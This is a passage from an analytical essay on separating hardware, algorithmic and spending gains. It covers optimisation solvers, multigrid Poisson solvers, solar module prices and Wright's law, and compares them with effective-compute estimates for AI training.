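Koch and colleagues have three of the four combinations. Their new solvers won't run on a 2001 computer at all, because they need instructions and 64-bit processing that it doesn't have. The 1,000x is therefore

(old solver, old machine / old solver, new machine) × (old solver, new machine / new solver, new machine)

where each term is a running time. The old solver's time on the new machine cancels out, so the product equals the total speed-up by definition, whether or not the gains interact. In practice it is only approximate, because Koch and colleagues measured hardware on different problems from the ones they used for algorithms. The hardware tests covered 33 linear programs, with gains from 16x to nearly 47x, and 16 network-flow problems.

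So 1,000x may well be a fair total, but the 50x from algorithms applies only on new computers. The study can't show how much a new solver would have gained on a 2001 machine, and the 50x includes any interaction between hardware and algorithms. Bixby's history has the same gap, because his mixed-integer test ran old and new versions of CPLEX on the same modern machines. It also doesn't explain how he measured the 1,600x for linear programs. Grötschel's example gives only the two factors and their product.

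Hardware and algorithm gains can either reinforce or offset each other. A 32-bit program can use at most four gigabytes of memory, and some of the best current methods for very large linear programs need far more, so on those problems better software also requires a better machine. Extra cores, however, help mainly by exploring many nodes of the search tree at once, while better algorithms aim to eliminate the tree. The old solvers solved 2 of the 339 mixed-integer problems without any branching and the new ones solved 25, and on those 25 most of the benefit of extra cores has gone. Koch and colleagues conclude that hardware and algorithms now help each other less than they used to.

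Algorithms also interact with one another. One preprocessing step may remove unknowns and let another step remove more. But if developers switch a feature off, the remaining ones often make up for part of the lost performance. Gundlach and colleagues found similar overlap among the components of a transformer.

### The time leap challenge

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran old and new SAT solvers on both an old and a new computer. They compared the old solvers on the new computer with the new solvers on the old one. The old computer was a 1999 Pentium III at 467 MHz, the oldest machine they could find that would run a modern operating system with enough memory. The new one was a 2019 server with Intel Xeon chips.

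Finding old solvers was harder than finding old computers. The source code of one leading solver, siege, seems to be lost, and another would run only on versions of Linux that no longer work on modern machines. Fichte and colleagues used three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019. They gave each solver 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. The table gives the number solved. The "any of the three" rows count a problem if at least one solver in the group solved it.

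| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Any of the three old solvers | 87 | 124 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| Any of the three new solvers | 124 | 198 |

The two teams each solved 124 problems. Individually, the new solvers did better, averaging 94 problems on the old machine, while the old solvers averaged 80 on the new one. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms have mattered at least as much as hardware, and Ho and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence for this in their study of language models. The comparison somewhat understates the new computer's advantage, because every solver used one core and the same small amount of memory on both machines.

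With the grouped counts in the interaction formula, each change alone multiplies the number solved by 124/87, or 1.43, and both together multiply it by 198/87, or 2.28. The ratio is 2.28 / (1.43 × 1.43), or about 1.1. There are two reasons this isn't a near-perfect case of gains that multiply, even though the ratio is close to 1.

The result depends on the choice of solvers. Glucose and siege give a ratio of 0.7, while MapleSat and Grasp give 2.4. On a machine twenty years newer, Grasp solved only three more problems, while siege solved two and a half times as many as it had on the old one, so there is no single hardware gain to multiply by the algorithm gain. MapleSat won the main SAT contest of 2019 but came last of the new solvers on the old computer. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation, but suspected that its developers had tuned it closely to modern hardware. If so, some of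 the apparent software improvement depends on running the solver on modern machines.

The other reason is that the number of problems solved within a time limit doesn't rise in proportion to speed. Suppose 200 problems each take 10,000 seconds with the old solver on the old machine. A machine ten times faster needs 1,000 seconds for each, so it solves none within the 900-second limit. A solver ten times faster on the old machine also solves none. With both, the speedups multiply to exactly a hundredfold, so each problem takes 100 seconds and all 200 are solved.

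How much a given speed-up raises the count depends on how many problems lie just beyond the limit. The people who compiled this set sampled the problems so that difficulty would follow a bell curve. On that curve, going from 87 to 124 solved is a shift of 0.47 standard deviations, and two such shifts would bring the count to about 156. The actual count was 198. This hints that new solvers and new machines reinforce each other, as MapleSat's results also suggest. The evidence is weak, because the calculation assumes that the same problems are hard for every solver, which the results for Grasp and siege make doubtful.

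A proper test would compare running times on the problems that all four combinations solved. Fichte and colleagues have made their raw data public, so this would take fairly little work. But the test would cover only problems that a 1990s solver could solve on a 1999 computer, which leaves out the problems where the biggest changes occurred.

More hardware does surprisingly little for problems that the old solvers could not solve. In the study by Koch and colleagues, raising the time limit from 2 to 24 hours on a modern machine, which is much like using a machine twelve times faster, let the old mixed-integer solvers solve only 14 more problems. Many of the rest needed a better algorithm. A statement such as "algorithms gave 50x and hardware gave 20x" suggests that a user with old software could have bought enough machines to make up the difference. That is roughly true for problems both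 generations of solvers can solve, at least if the machines are faster and not just more numerous, but it may be badly wrong for the others.

### Spending and bigger problems

The products also don't account for prices or spending. Bixby's 1,600x and Koch and colleagues' 20x each compare the speeds of two computers without dividing by price. The studies also don't count how many computers people bought for optimisation or what companies spent on developing solvers. The closest AI equivalent to Bixby's 2.63x a year is price-performance (1.35x) times the software factor (3.0x), or about 4x a year. The tenfold AI rate also includes spending and longer training runs, so comparing it with a solver total would overstate AI's progress relative to that of solvers.

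Extra spending can still inflate a solver's measured speedup unnoticed. Koch and colleagues describe a linear program with 29 million unknowns, published in 2008, that no solver could handle at first. In 2009 CPLEX solved it in 139 days using eight threads. About ten years later, modern software solved it in 16.5 hours, 200 times faster, but on a machine with 88 cores and two terabytes of memory. Some of the speedup therefore came from using a much bigger computer, which an AI forecaster would record as spending.

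Fixed problem sets also don't capture changes in what people use solvers for. In 1999 the largest linear program that Bixby's test machine could hold had about 1.7 million unknowns. By 2020 the developers of the Xpress solver had a linear program from practical use with more than 200 million unknowns, which took about an hour and a half to solve. A user who moved from the smaller model to the larger one may have waited just as long for an answer but received a far more detailed plan.

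## Physical simulation: algorithmic gains expressed as computer speed

Solver researchers had to time old and new programs on a set of problems, and the measured gain depended on which problems were in the set. For one standard problem in physical simulation, a formula gives the gain from better algorithms. The gain grows with the size of the problem, and researchers have compared it with Moore's law since at least 1992.

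### The Poisson equation on a grid

The Poisson equation gives the electric potential at every point in space from the positions of electric charges. It also gives the gravitational potential of a set of masses and the pressure in a flowing liquid. A computer can't store a value for every point, so it divides a cube into n cells along each side and computes one value per cell, which makes n^3 unknowns. Each cell has an equation in which six times its own value, minus the values of its six neighbours, equals a known number set by the charge in that cell. Every cell affects every other through its neighbours, so the computer has to solve all the equations together.

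The US Department of Energy's *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation Volume 2* (2004) explains why this step comes to take up most of the running time in many simulations. A program that follows a fluid through time may need to solve for the pressure again at every time step, while the rest of the program typically does a fixed amount of work per cell. If the solver's work grows faster than the number of cells, its share of the running time rises to 90%, then 99%, then 99.9% as the grid gets finer.

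### From n^7 operations to n^3

Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method, removes one unknown at a time. If the computer numbers the cells row by row and layer by layer, a cell's neighbour in the next layer is n^2 places further down the list. Removing an unknown then changes a block of about n^2 by n^2 numbers, which takes n^4 operations, so removing all n^3 unknowns takes n^7. The method also has to store about n^5 numbers, or a billion when n is 64, although the answer contains only 262,144.

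Later methods start from a guess and improve it. Gauss-Seidel sweeps through the grid and resets each cell to be consistent with its neighbours, but needs about n^2 sweeps because corrections spread slowly. Successive over-relaxation makes each correction larger than Gauss-Seidel would and needs only about n sweeps. The conjugate gradient method chooses corrections that don't undo earlier ones. With a good preconditioner (a quickly computed approximate solution that guides the search), it needs about the square root of n steps.

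Multigrid uses the fact that an error spread smoothly over many cells is slow to remove on a fine grid but quick to remove on a coarse one. It passes the problem to a grid with half as many cells per side, then to a coarser one, and so on. The work on all the grids together is proportional to

n^3 × (1 + 1/8 + 1/64 + ...) = (8/7) × n^3

Full multigrid starts on the coarsest grid to get a good first guess, so a fixed number of passes is enough at any n. The table uses textbook counts and omits constant and logarithmic factors.

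| Method | Operations | Gain over elimination, n = 64 | Gain over elimination, n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banded Gaussian elimination | n^7 | 1x | 1x |
| Gauss-Seidel | n^5 | 4,096x | 16,384x |
| Successive over-relaxation | n^4 | 262,000x | 2.1 million |
| Conjugate gradients, preconditioned | n^3.5 | 2.1 million | 24 million |
| Full multigrid | n^3 | 17 million | 268 million |

The constants can matter. If multigrid took 50 operations for every one counted here and elimination took two, the gain at n = 64 would be about 670,000x instead of 17 million. The gain also depends on the elimination method used as the baseline. Numbering the cells in a better order reduces elimination to about n^6 operations, which lowers multigrid's gain at n = 64 to 262,000x.

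### A gain with no single value

Doubling n multiplies multigrid's gain over banded elimination by 16, so the gain depends on the grid size people want to use, which depends on their computers.

Suppose a laboratory can run 4.4 × 10^12 operations, just enough for elimination at n = 64. Multigrid gives the same answer with one seventeen-millionth of the work. If the laboratory used all its operations on multigrid instead, it could solve a grid with 16,384 cells per side, though it would probably run out of memory first, since that grid has 4.4 trillion cells. Elimination would need 3.2 × 10^29 operations for the same grid, which makes the gain 7 × 10^16. Both gains are correct. The factor of 17 million is the saving on the original problem, while the factor of 7 × 10^16 compares the two methods on the largest problem multigrid can solve with the same number of operations.

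In general, a budget of C operations buys multigrid a grid with n = C^(1/3). Elimination would need n^7 operations for the same grid, so

effective compute, with elimination as the reference = C^(7/3)

Effective compute here grows as C^2.33, which has the same form as the C^1.42 result for the transformer and the LSTM. If computers get 1.59x faster a year and everybody runs multigrid on the largest grid their computers can handle, multigrid's gain over elimination grows 1.85x a year even if nobody improves the algorithm.

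The user's gain in resolution is much smaller than the gain in effective compute. A tenfold faster computer gives a multigrid user 2.15 times as many cells per side and an elimination user 1.39 times as many. Elimination would need a computer 215 times faster to match the multigrid user's gain, so effective compute rises 215-fold.

### What the Moore's-law chart multiplied

Rüde, Willcox and colleagues (2016), in *Research and Education in Computational Science and Engineering*, plot these methods beside Moore's law for n = 64. Each line rises by a factor of about 16.8 million, or 24 doublings. The match depends on the grid size, since 64^4 happens to equal 2^24. With n = 32, the algorithmic gain would have been a sixteenth of the hardware gain, and with n = 128, sixteen times as large. For finer grids, Rüde and colleagues note, the algorithmic gain exceeds the hardware gain by an arbitrarily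 large factor.

The chart goes back at least to a 1992 US government report on computing, according to *Missing Mathematics for Extreme-scale CFD* (Keyes, 2012), slides by a mathematician who helped edit the Energy Department's report. On fixed hardware, the algorithmic gain reduces six months of computing to one second. Running the best algorithm on the best hardware multiplies the algorithmic and hardware gains, each a factor of 16 million, for a total of 2.8 × 10^14, which would reduce nine million years of computing to one second.

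The first volume of the Energy Department's *A Science-Based Case for Large-Scale Simulation* (2003) says under its own version of the chart that the gains "typically can be combined (that is, multiplied together)". For a fixed grid, this is an identity, like the one for the cost of retraining GPT-2, because running time is the number of operations divided by the number performed per second.

The hardware factor doesn't include spending. Rüde and colleagues define it as arithmetic power per square centimetre of silicon, at roughly constant electrical power. Keyes uses transistor density, and the 2003 report uses processing rates. None of these measures includes price or the extra chips in a larger machine. As with the solver products, the closest AI equivalent is price-performance times software, and even that comparison holds only if a square centimetre of silicon costs the same throughout.

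The period of these gains is less clear than their total. Rüde and colleagues date the algorithms from a 1947 paper on elimination to a 1974 paper on multigrid, and write that Moore's law gave 24 doublings over the same time. But at their rate of one doubling every 18 months, 24 doublings take 36 years, and the 27 years between the two papers allow only 18 doublings. The 2003 report gives the period as four decades.

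| Period assumed for the algorithms | Yearly gain at n = 64 |
|---|---|
| 27 years (1947 to 1974) | 1.85x |
| 36 years (24 doublings of 18 months) | 1.59x |
| 40 years | 1.52x |

The chart is good evidence for the size of the algorithmic gain, but it is a poor guide to the gain's yearly rate or to future gains. A solver needs at least n^3 operations to write out the answer, so multigrid already has the lowest possible exponent. Later researchers could reduce the constant or extend the method to harder equations, but they couldn't repeat the fall from n^7 to n^3.

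### Effective speed in fusion and combustion

The charts for whole simulation codes look more like effective compute in AI. In its chapter on plasma physics, the US Department of Energy plots the "effective speed" of fusion simulations over about thirty years and attributes the rise to faster hardware and better algorithms. Keyes reproduces a similar chart from the combustion chapter, with "effective gigaFLOPS" (billions of operations per second) on the vertical axis and the years 1980 to 2010 on the horizontal axis.

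Effective speed is presumably each computer's speed multiplied by the reduction in operations from better methods. A machine that performs 10 billion operations per second, running a method that needs a tenth as many operations as the old one, would then count as 100 effective gigaFLOPS. But the captions give no formula and name no reference method, so readers cannot recover the separate factors from them.

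The combustion chart marks changes in method and machines, including a Cray 2 and an IBM SP3. These were large supercomputers, and combustion researchers typically ran their code on 128 to 1,024 of the SP3's processors. The hardware gains in this chart, unlike those in the Poisson chart, therefore very likely come partly from buying larger machines, but the chart doesn't show what the machines cost.

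Keyes also gives figures from winners of the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for fast scientific computing. These figures show why the difference matters.

| Measure | Start | End | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed delivered to a real application | 1 gigaFLOPS (1988) | 1.35 million gigaFLOPS (2008) | 2.03x |
| Cost per gigaFLOPS delivered | $2.5 million (1989) | $8 (2009) | 1.88x cheaper |

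Dividing the gain in speed by the gain in price-performance gives a factor of 4.3, which would be the growth in spending if the same machines had won both prizes. The prizes were separate categories, so spending on the fastest machines could have grown much more. These figures also count only operations actually performed, so they leave out gains from better algorithms that need fewer operations. Effective speed includes those gains, but readers then need to know how much of the speed came from the algorithm and how much from a bigger budget.

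Much of the algorithmic gain in combustion simulation came from avoiding unnecessary work. Sound travels far faster than a slow flame, and a simple program has to take time steps short enough to follow the sound. A "low Mach number" method removes the sound waves from the equations, so it can take longer steps. It saves more steps when the flow is slower relative to sound, so the gain depends on the physics as well as the grid size.

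Adaptive meshing uses small cells only where they are needed, such as around the flame front. The US Department of Energy estimates that this cut the number of operations by a factor of 10 to 100 at the problem sizes of the time. The work grew as the fourth power of the resolution with a uniform grid and a simple method, but researchers observed growth between the third and fourth powers with adaptive meshing.

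The fusion and combustion researchers also used effective speed for forecasting, much as Cotra used effective compute sixteen years later. In the plasma chapter, the fusion researchers estimated that complete models of planned experiments would need 100 to 10,000 times more effective speed, and they expected the past trend to continue. Another combustion chart places future simulations on a scale of effective gigaFLOPS running to 2010. In the climate chapter, the researchers were more cautious because they considered better algorithms harder to predict than better hardware. By 2012 Keyes was warning that "extrapolating exponentials is unwise".

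### Where the gains stop multiplying

Adaptive meshing shows how the gains from two good algorithms can overlap. The 2003 report notes that combining the gains becomes "more subtle" with adaptive grids, and the operation counts suggest why. For N cells, elimination takes N^(7/3) operations and multigrid takes N. Suppose an adaptive mesh needs a hundredth of the cells and the formulas still apply.

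| Change | Gain over elimination on a uniform grid |
|---|---|
| Adaptive mesh alone | 100^(7/3), or about 46,000x |
| Multigrid alone | N^(4/3) |
| Both | 100 × N^(4/3) |

The separate gains overlap, so multiplying them would overstate the total by a factor of 464. Using fewer cells cuts the work of elimination enormously but the work of multigrid only a hundredfold, because multigrid was already efficient on large grids. The gains from a transformer's components also overlapped.

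Algorithms can also be poorly suited to the hardware they run on. The US Department of Energy reports that large plasma codes ran at only 2% to 10% of peak speed on IBM machines, because the processors spent much of their time waiting for data. By 2012, according to Keyes, fetching a number from main memory took about a thousand times as long as one arithmetic operation. Elimination can do much more arithmetic than multigrid on each number it fetches. If elimination ran at 50% of peak and multigrid at 5%, the 17-million-fold reduction in operations would make multigrid only 1.7 million times faster. Keyes argues that the methods with the lowest operation counts may suit future machines poorly, because the people who designed those methods assumed that arithmetic took most of the time.

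Larger machines can also make a good algorithm more valuable. Rüde and colleagues note that parallel computers usually gain memory and processors in proportion, and that users fill the memory with bigger problems. Suppose a laboratory buys a machine a thousand times larger and uses ten times as many cells per side. Multigrid needs a thousand times more operations, so a one-hour job still takes an hour if the processors share the work perfectly. Elimination needs ten million times more, so the job takes 10,000 hours, or more than a year, and its storage, which grows as n^5, no longer fits in memory. A laboratory using elimination would therefore have little reason to buy the bigger machine. In practice, processors share the work imperfectly. The combustion code used 128 processors well but lost efficiency between 128 and 1,024, mainly because its solver needed so much communication.

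Better methods and faster computers were similarly linked in lattice quantum chromodynamics, which simulates quarks on a four-dimensional grid. The computation required rises with the seventh power of the resolution, so a method that gives the same accuracy at half the resolution can need up to 128 times less computation, before counting its extra work at each grid point. In 2004 physicists reported that such methods had recently helped far more than faster computers. But the new methods needed much more computing power than the old ones, and the most promising were still impractical for realistic quark masses.

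A faster solver speeds up the whole simulation by a smaller factor, because the rest of the program takes as long as before. Replacing elimination with multigrid at n = 64 cuts the solver's operations by a factor of about 17 million. If everything else in the program takes 1,000 operations per cell, the total for the complete run falls by a factor of about 17,000, and almost all the remaining time is spent outside the solver.

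### Derived exponents and fitted ones

Algorithmic gains are easier to measure in the Poisson example than in AI. The exponents of 7 and 3 come from counting operations, so a researcher can calculate how much work elimination would take at n = 10,000 without running it. In AI, the equivalent figure comes from extending a curve fitted to smaller models. The Poisson goal is also better defined, since both methods solve the same equations and a finer grid has a known number of cells. No comparable formula links a language model's loss or benchmark score to the work required.

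That advantage gets smaller in real simulations. Multigrid easily reaches n^3 on a uniform cube, but Rüde and colleagues warn that its simpler versions can lose this efficiency when a material varies from place to place or behaves differently in different directions. In a fusion plasma, for example, heat and particles move much more easily along the magnetic field than across it. Researchers then have to measure how the amount of computation grows, as they did for the combustion code, so their exponents are estimates like those in AI.

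The Poisson case therefore supports multiplying hardware and algorithmic gains only for a fixed grid and a stated pair of methods, with utilisation included. It also proves that a scale-dependent gain can be real and can grow without limit, which the small experiments on language models can only suggest. But the largest gains compare multigrid with calculations that nobody would have run. At n = 16,384, elimination would need 7 × 10^16 times as much computation as multigrid, so without a better method a laboratory would have used a coarser grid.

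## Solar panels: keeping price, quantity and spending apart

The figures for solvers and simulations leave out most of what people spent on computers, usually without explanation. Researchers who compare dozens of technologies leave spending out on purpose. They measure how much better or cheaper one unit of a technology gets each year, and track the number of units people buy separately. Solar panels illustrate the difference between these two measures well, because their price has fallen for decades while installations have grown rapidly.

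### What counts as improvement

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compiled data on 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium and transistors. They measured progress by the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit. They included a technology only if its unit kept the same function throughout and they could find both cost and production figures for at least ten years in a row. They used production to test explanations for falling costs and didn't count it as progress.

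A table in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) lists unit cost and production side by side. Unit cost fell about 7% a year both for the automotive industry and for phthalic anhydride, an industrial chemical. By the usual definition, the two technologies improved equally fast, even though production grew 2.6% a year for the automotive industry and 6.3% for the chemical.

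In slides on measuring technical progress, Christopher Magee (2007), an engineer at MIT, similarly restricts himself to technical capability and sets aside how widely a technology spreads. His units include watts per kilogram and bits per second per dollar. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) count reliable measurements of this kind for only a little over 30 technological fields, which cover less than 15% of US patents, so they used patent data to estimate how fast the other fields improve. According to ITIF (2020), a US technology think tank, the estimates for 1,757 fields range from 1.9% a year for hair-removal and wrinkle devices to 288.8% for client-server network software, with more than 60% of the fields below 12.5%.

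### Price, spending and capacity

Solar buyers pay by the watt of capacity, meaning the power a panel delivers under standard test conditions. The amount they get is

capacity bought = spending / price per watt

Suppose a company spends $1 billion on panels at $0.10 per watt and gets 10 gigawatts (GW). The next year the price falls 10%, to $0.09, and the company spends 20% more. It gets 13.3 GW, or 33% more, since 1.20 / 0.90 = 1.33. The datasets would record the 10% fall in price regardless of what the company spent. If both trends continued for ten years, the company would be buying 17.8 times as much capacity. Cheaper panels would contribute a factor of 2.9 and bigger budgets a factor of 6.2. The same identity applies to training compute, with FLOP in place of watts.

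In the real figures, falling prices contributed more than rising spending to the growth in capacity installed each year. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, list three estimates of the 2012 price of a module (the panel without its mounting or wiring), which average $0.80 per watt. PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* puts the price at about $0.09 per watt at the end of 2025. *Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2026*, from IEA PVPS, an international research programme on solar power, gives the capacity installed each year.

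| | 2012 | 2025 | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module price per watt | $0.80 | $0.09 | −15% |
| Capacity installed | 30 GW | 698 GW | +27% |
| Implied spending on modules | $24 billion | $63 billion | +8% |

The last row is the product of the other two, assuming that everyone paid the benchmark price. The 2012 price is in 2015 dollars and the 2025 price is in current ones, so the price fell somewhat faster in real terms. On these figures, buyers got 23 times as much capacity for less than three times the money, and the fall in price accounts for about 70% of the growth in capacity on a log scale.

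Growth in annual installations slowed from 93% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 16% in 2025. Total installed capacity worldwide reached 2,973 GW in 2025. About 90 GW of that year's installations is an expert estimate added to the documented figures.

Over short periods, prices are a poor guide to technology. TOPCon modules, now the leading type, cost $0.140 per watt in November 2023, according to pv magazine's *China module prices hit record lows, operating rates estimated around 60%* (2023). The price later fell to about $0.09. In August 2026 it was back up to $0.108, according to pv magazine's *China TOPCon solar module prices rise on upstream cost pressure* (2026), but the technology had not got worse. Factories could make far more panels than people wanted, and IEA PVPS puts manufacturers' combined losses since early 2024 at nearly $5 billion, so part of the earlier fall came from selling at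 a loss. Kavlak and colleagues study costs instead of prices for this reason. Price-performance figures for AI chips have the same weakness, since a chip maker can change its profit margin without changing the chip.

The identity is only useful if spending and capacity refer to the same purchases, and the 2025 figures for complete solar systems, which include installation, probably don't. *Snapshot of photovoltaics* (Jäger-Waldau, 2026) reports that investment fell 11.5% that year, to $436 billion, while new capacity rose 15%. Dividing 0.885 by 1.15 gives 0.77, an apparent fall of 23% in the cost per watt, which nobody measured. Combining the paper's investment figures with the IEA PVPS capacity figures gives a fall of 11% for small systems and 36% for large plants. It's hard to believe that large plants got 36% cheaper in a year when module prices had stopped falling. Some of the money for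 plants finished in 2025 was probably counted in 2024.

### Wright's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright proposed, from data on aircraft, that unit cost falls as a power of cumulative production:

cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−w)

Every doubling of cumulative production then cuts the cost by the same percentage, called the learning rate. ITRPV (2026), the industry's technology roadmap, gives a rate of 26% for solar modules from 1976 to 2025, so w is about 0.43. Fraunhofer ISE's *Photovoltaics Report* (2026) gives 26.7%, while Our World in Data's *Solar panel prices have fallen by around 20%* gives the lower rate of about 20%. World capacity grew 31% in 2025, which predicts a price fall of 8% to 11% at these rates. The price rose slightly by the end of the year, so the law describes price changes over decades better than those in single years.

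*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) gives the usual explanation, which is that cumulative production stands for experience, and experienced firms find ways to cut costs. If that's right, price and quantity are not independent. Extra spending buys more panels, which makes later panels cheaper, so the same budget then buys more.

The size of the effect is easy to work out for steady growth. Let s be the yearly growth of spending, m the fall in price and g the growth of capacity bought, all in logarithms. The identity gives g = s + m. Wright's law gives m = w × g, once cumulative production grows as fast as yearly production. Together they give

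g = s / (1 − w)

The table uses w = 0.43 and asks what happens when growth in spending drops from 20% to 5% a year.

| Case | Spending | Price | Capacity bought, per year | Capacity bought, over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past trend | +20% | −13% | +38% | 25-fold |
| Spending slows, price independent | +5% | −13% | +21% | 6.6-fold |
| Spending slows, price follows Wright's law | +5% | −3.7% | +9% | 2.4-fold |

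If Wright's law is causal, the middle row is wrong because it keeps the old rate of price decline even though production is growing more slowly. In practice, the decline would slow gradually, because growth in the industry's cumulative production would take years to settle at the lower rate.

But Wright's law may not be causal. Cheaper panels also attract more buyers, which produces the same correlation. Costs might instead fall with time alone, as in Moore's law, which Nagy and colleagues generalise to mean that a technology's cost falls by a steady percentage each year. They tested both laws by using only the data available at an earlier date to forecast later costs. Wright's law was the most accurate, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate.

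An observation by the economist Devendra Sahal explains the near tie. If cost falls at a steady rate m and cumulative production grows at a steady rate g, then cost follows Wright's law with w = m/g, whatever caused it to fall. Nagy and colleagues found roughly steady growth of cumulative production in almost every technology, and the measured values of w were close to m/g. A model that included both time and production fitted the past well but forecast badly, which they take as a sign that the effects of time and production are hard to separate. To tell the laws apart, researchers would need technologies whose production fell, and Nagy and colleagues' database has few of them. AI forecasters have the same trouble separating the effects of software and compute.

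### How Kavlak and colleagues divided the fall in cost

Another approach is to look inside the product. The cost of making a module fell from $29.07 per watt in 1980 to $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars, or about 10% a year. Kavlak and colleagues start with an equation for that cost, which in simplified form is

cost per watt = (silicon + other materials + plant costs) / (watts per module × yield)

The terms on top are in dollars per module, and yield is the share of output that isn't faulty. Each term breaks down further. Silicon cost, for example, depends on the area of the wafers (the thin slices of silicon that become cells), the amount of silicon in each and the price of silicon. Plant costs per module, such as labour and electricity, fall as factories grow. At the rate the study assumes, they are about 46% lower in a factory ten times larger.

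The difficulty is that these factors multiply and all changed at once. Suppose a product costs $10, and two factors each halve its cost, to $2.50. Either change alone would have saved $5, which makes $10 of savings, although the cost fell by only $7.50. Taking the changes in order credits $5 to whichever came first and $2.50 to the other. Kavlak and colleagues avoid this by working in logarithms. For each part of the cost,

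contribution of a factor = average cost × ln(multiple by which the factor changed that part)

where

average cost = (new cost − old cost) / (ln new cost − ln old cost)

In the example the average is $5.41. Each halving contributes $5.41 × ln(1/2), or −$3.75, and the two add up to the whole fall.

A real module needs a separate calculation for each part of its cost, because some factors affect every part and others only one. The formula gives an average silicon cost of $3.48 per watt between 1980 and 2001. Over that period, the share of light that modules turned into electricity rose from 8% to 13%, which reduced silicon cost per watt by $3.48 × ln(13/8), or $1.69. Higher efficiency also spread the cost of other materials and the plant over more watts, so in total it reduced module cost by $5.96 per watt. Silicon's price fell 3.5-fold, a much bigger change than the 1.6-fold gain in efficiency,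 but this reduced module cost by less, $4.38 per watt, because it affected only silicon.

| Factor | Share of fall, 1980–2001 | Share of fall, 2001–2012 | Share of fall, 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Cost of other materials | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Price of silicon | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Silicon used | 15% | 8% | 14% |
| Wafer area | 11% | 16% | 11% |
| Plant size | 8% | 36% | 11% |
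| Yield | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other plant costs | −5% | 4% | −4% |

The last column gives shares of the dollars saved, and almost 90% of those dollars were saved before 2001, when panels were expensive. Percentage rates matter more for forecasting. Weighting each period by its percentage fall instead would raise plant size's share to about 19%, level with efficiency's.

Kavlak and colleagues then assign each factor to a broader cause, attributing 59% of the fall to research and development, 22% to economies of scale and 7% to learning on the factory floor. If half the research was private, and so paid for by the growing market, then market growth was behind about 60% of the fall. This supports the idea that spending lowers prices, though the one-half share is an assumption. They also estimate that up to 23% of the fall came from outside the solar industry, from chipmakers for example, and more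 spending on solar would not have produced that part.

The share of the fall in cost attributed to each cause depends on the equation used. An earlier study by Gregory Nemet attributed 46% of the fall between 1980 and 2001 to plant size, whereas Kavlak and colleagues get 8%. Nemet assumed that all costs fall as plants get larger, while Kavlak and colleagues assume this only for plant costs. They also measure silicon per module instead of per watt. Silicon per watt falls when modules get more efficient, so a study that counted both this fall and the efficiency gain in full would count efficiency twice. In AI, gains from low-precision arithmetic can be counted twice in the same way.

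### What it would take to do this for AI

A similar study of AI would begin with the cost of training a model to a fixed target, such as GPT-2's score. Dollars per FLOP breaks down fairly easily into the price of chips, their peak speed and their utilisation. The number of FLOP needed is much harder to break down than the cost of a solar panel. Solar engineers know how efficiency and wafer area affect the cost per watt, but nobody has an equation for how much compute a better text filter saves.

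The logarithmic method also assumes that a factor changes its part of the cost by the same multiple regardless of the other factors. This assumption fails for transformers because the gains from their components overlap, so the logarithms of the separate gains would not add up to the logarithm of the measured gain.

Researchers could get around both problems by sorting the changes between GPT-2 and nanochat into five groups, such as network design, optimiser and data, and training all 32 combinations of old and new. Averaging each group's effect over every possible order of introduction would then divide the whole gain, including the overlaps, among the groups. OpenAI's original run would cost roughly $7,000 on today's hardware, if chips have become six times cheaper to use. If no combination costs more than the all-old version, the 32 runs would cost at most $230,000 before tuning, which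 an AI company could easily afford. However, the shares would apply only at GPT-2's level, and repeating the experiment near the frontier would be extremely expensive because it would mean training with the old methods there.

### The AI rate with spending removed

Of the four factors in the tenfold AI rate, only price-performance and software belong in a technology dataset. A bigger budget doesn't make computation cheaper, and neither does keeping the same chips busy for longer. Without spending and run length, the rate is

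1.35 × 3.0 ≈ 4x a year

The software factor is still the weak point. With values from 1.6x to 10x, the product runs from about 2.2x to 13.5x.

| | Gain per dollar, per year | Growth in total bought or used, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Solar capacity, 2012–2025 | 1.18x | 1.27x |
| Training compute | 1.35x | 3.6x |
| Effective compute | 4x | 10.8x |

Only figures in the same column should be compared. Comparing AI's 10.8x with solar's 1.18x would suggest that AI improves 14 times as fast on the log scale, but the ratio is about eight when both figures exclude spending.

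Price-performance can fairly be compared with solar's dollars per watt, or with Nagy and colleagues' memory chip series, because a FLOP at a stated precision is a standard unit, much like a watt. The 4x needs a different comparison because it also includes better ways of using the hardware. The best match is probably DNA sequencing, one of the 53 technologies studied in Farmer and Lafond's *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). That series records the cost per human-size genome, according to the data notes in Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025). A laboratory can cut that cost with cheaper machines or a better method, while the genome stays the same size. The solver and simulation totals are also suitable where they compare the same problem on machines of similar price.

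AI's software factor needs a fixed target for the same reason. Nobody sells effective compute by the unit, and if the target is whatever the best model can do this year, the unit changes every year and can't form a consistent series for the dataset. Nagy and colleagues warn of a milder version of this problem in their own data, since a modern transistor may perform quite differently from an early one. Retraining GPT-2 is a fixed unit, so it is a safer entry than the 4x. Its cost fell about 2.5x a year, including hardware improvements, which is a 60% annual fall compared with solar's 15%. The patent-based estimates include a rate near 4x, if the 288.8% for network software is a simple yearly increase, but nobody measured that rate directly.

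However, the rate per dollar is the wrong number for predicting how much people will build. A grid planner needs to know how many gigawatts are coming, which depends only partly on panel prices. TaiyangNews' *Global Solar PV Installs Hit 664 GW In 2025; 8% Drop Ahead* reports that the trade body SolarPower Europe expects installations to fall from 664 GW in 2025 to 612 GW in 2026, or to rise to 724 GW in its high scenario. IEA PVPS finds that permits and grid connections increasingly limit new projects, more than module costs do.

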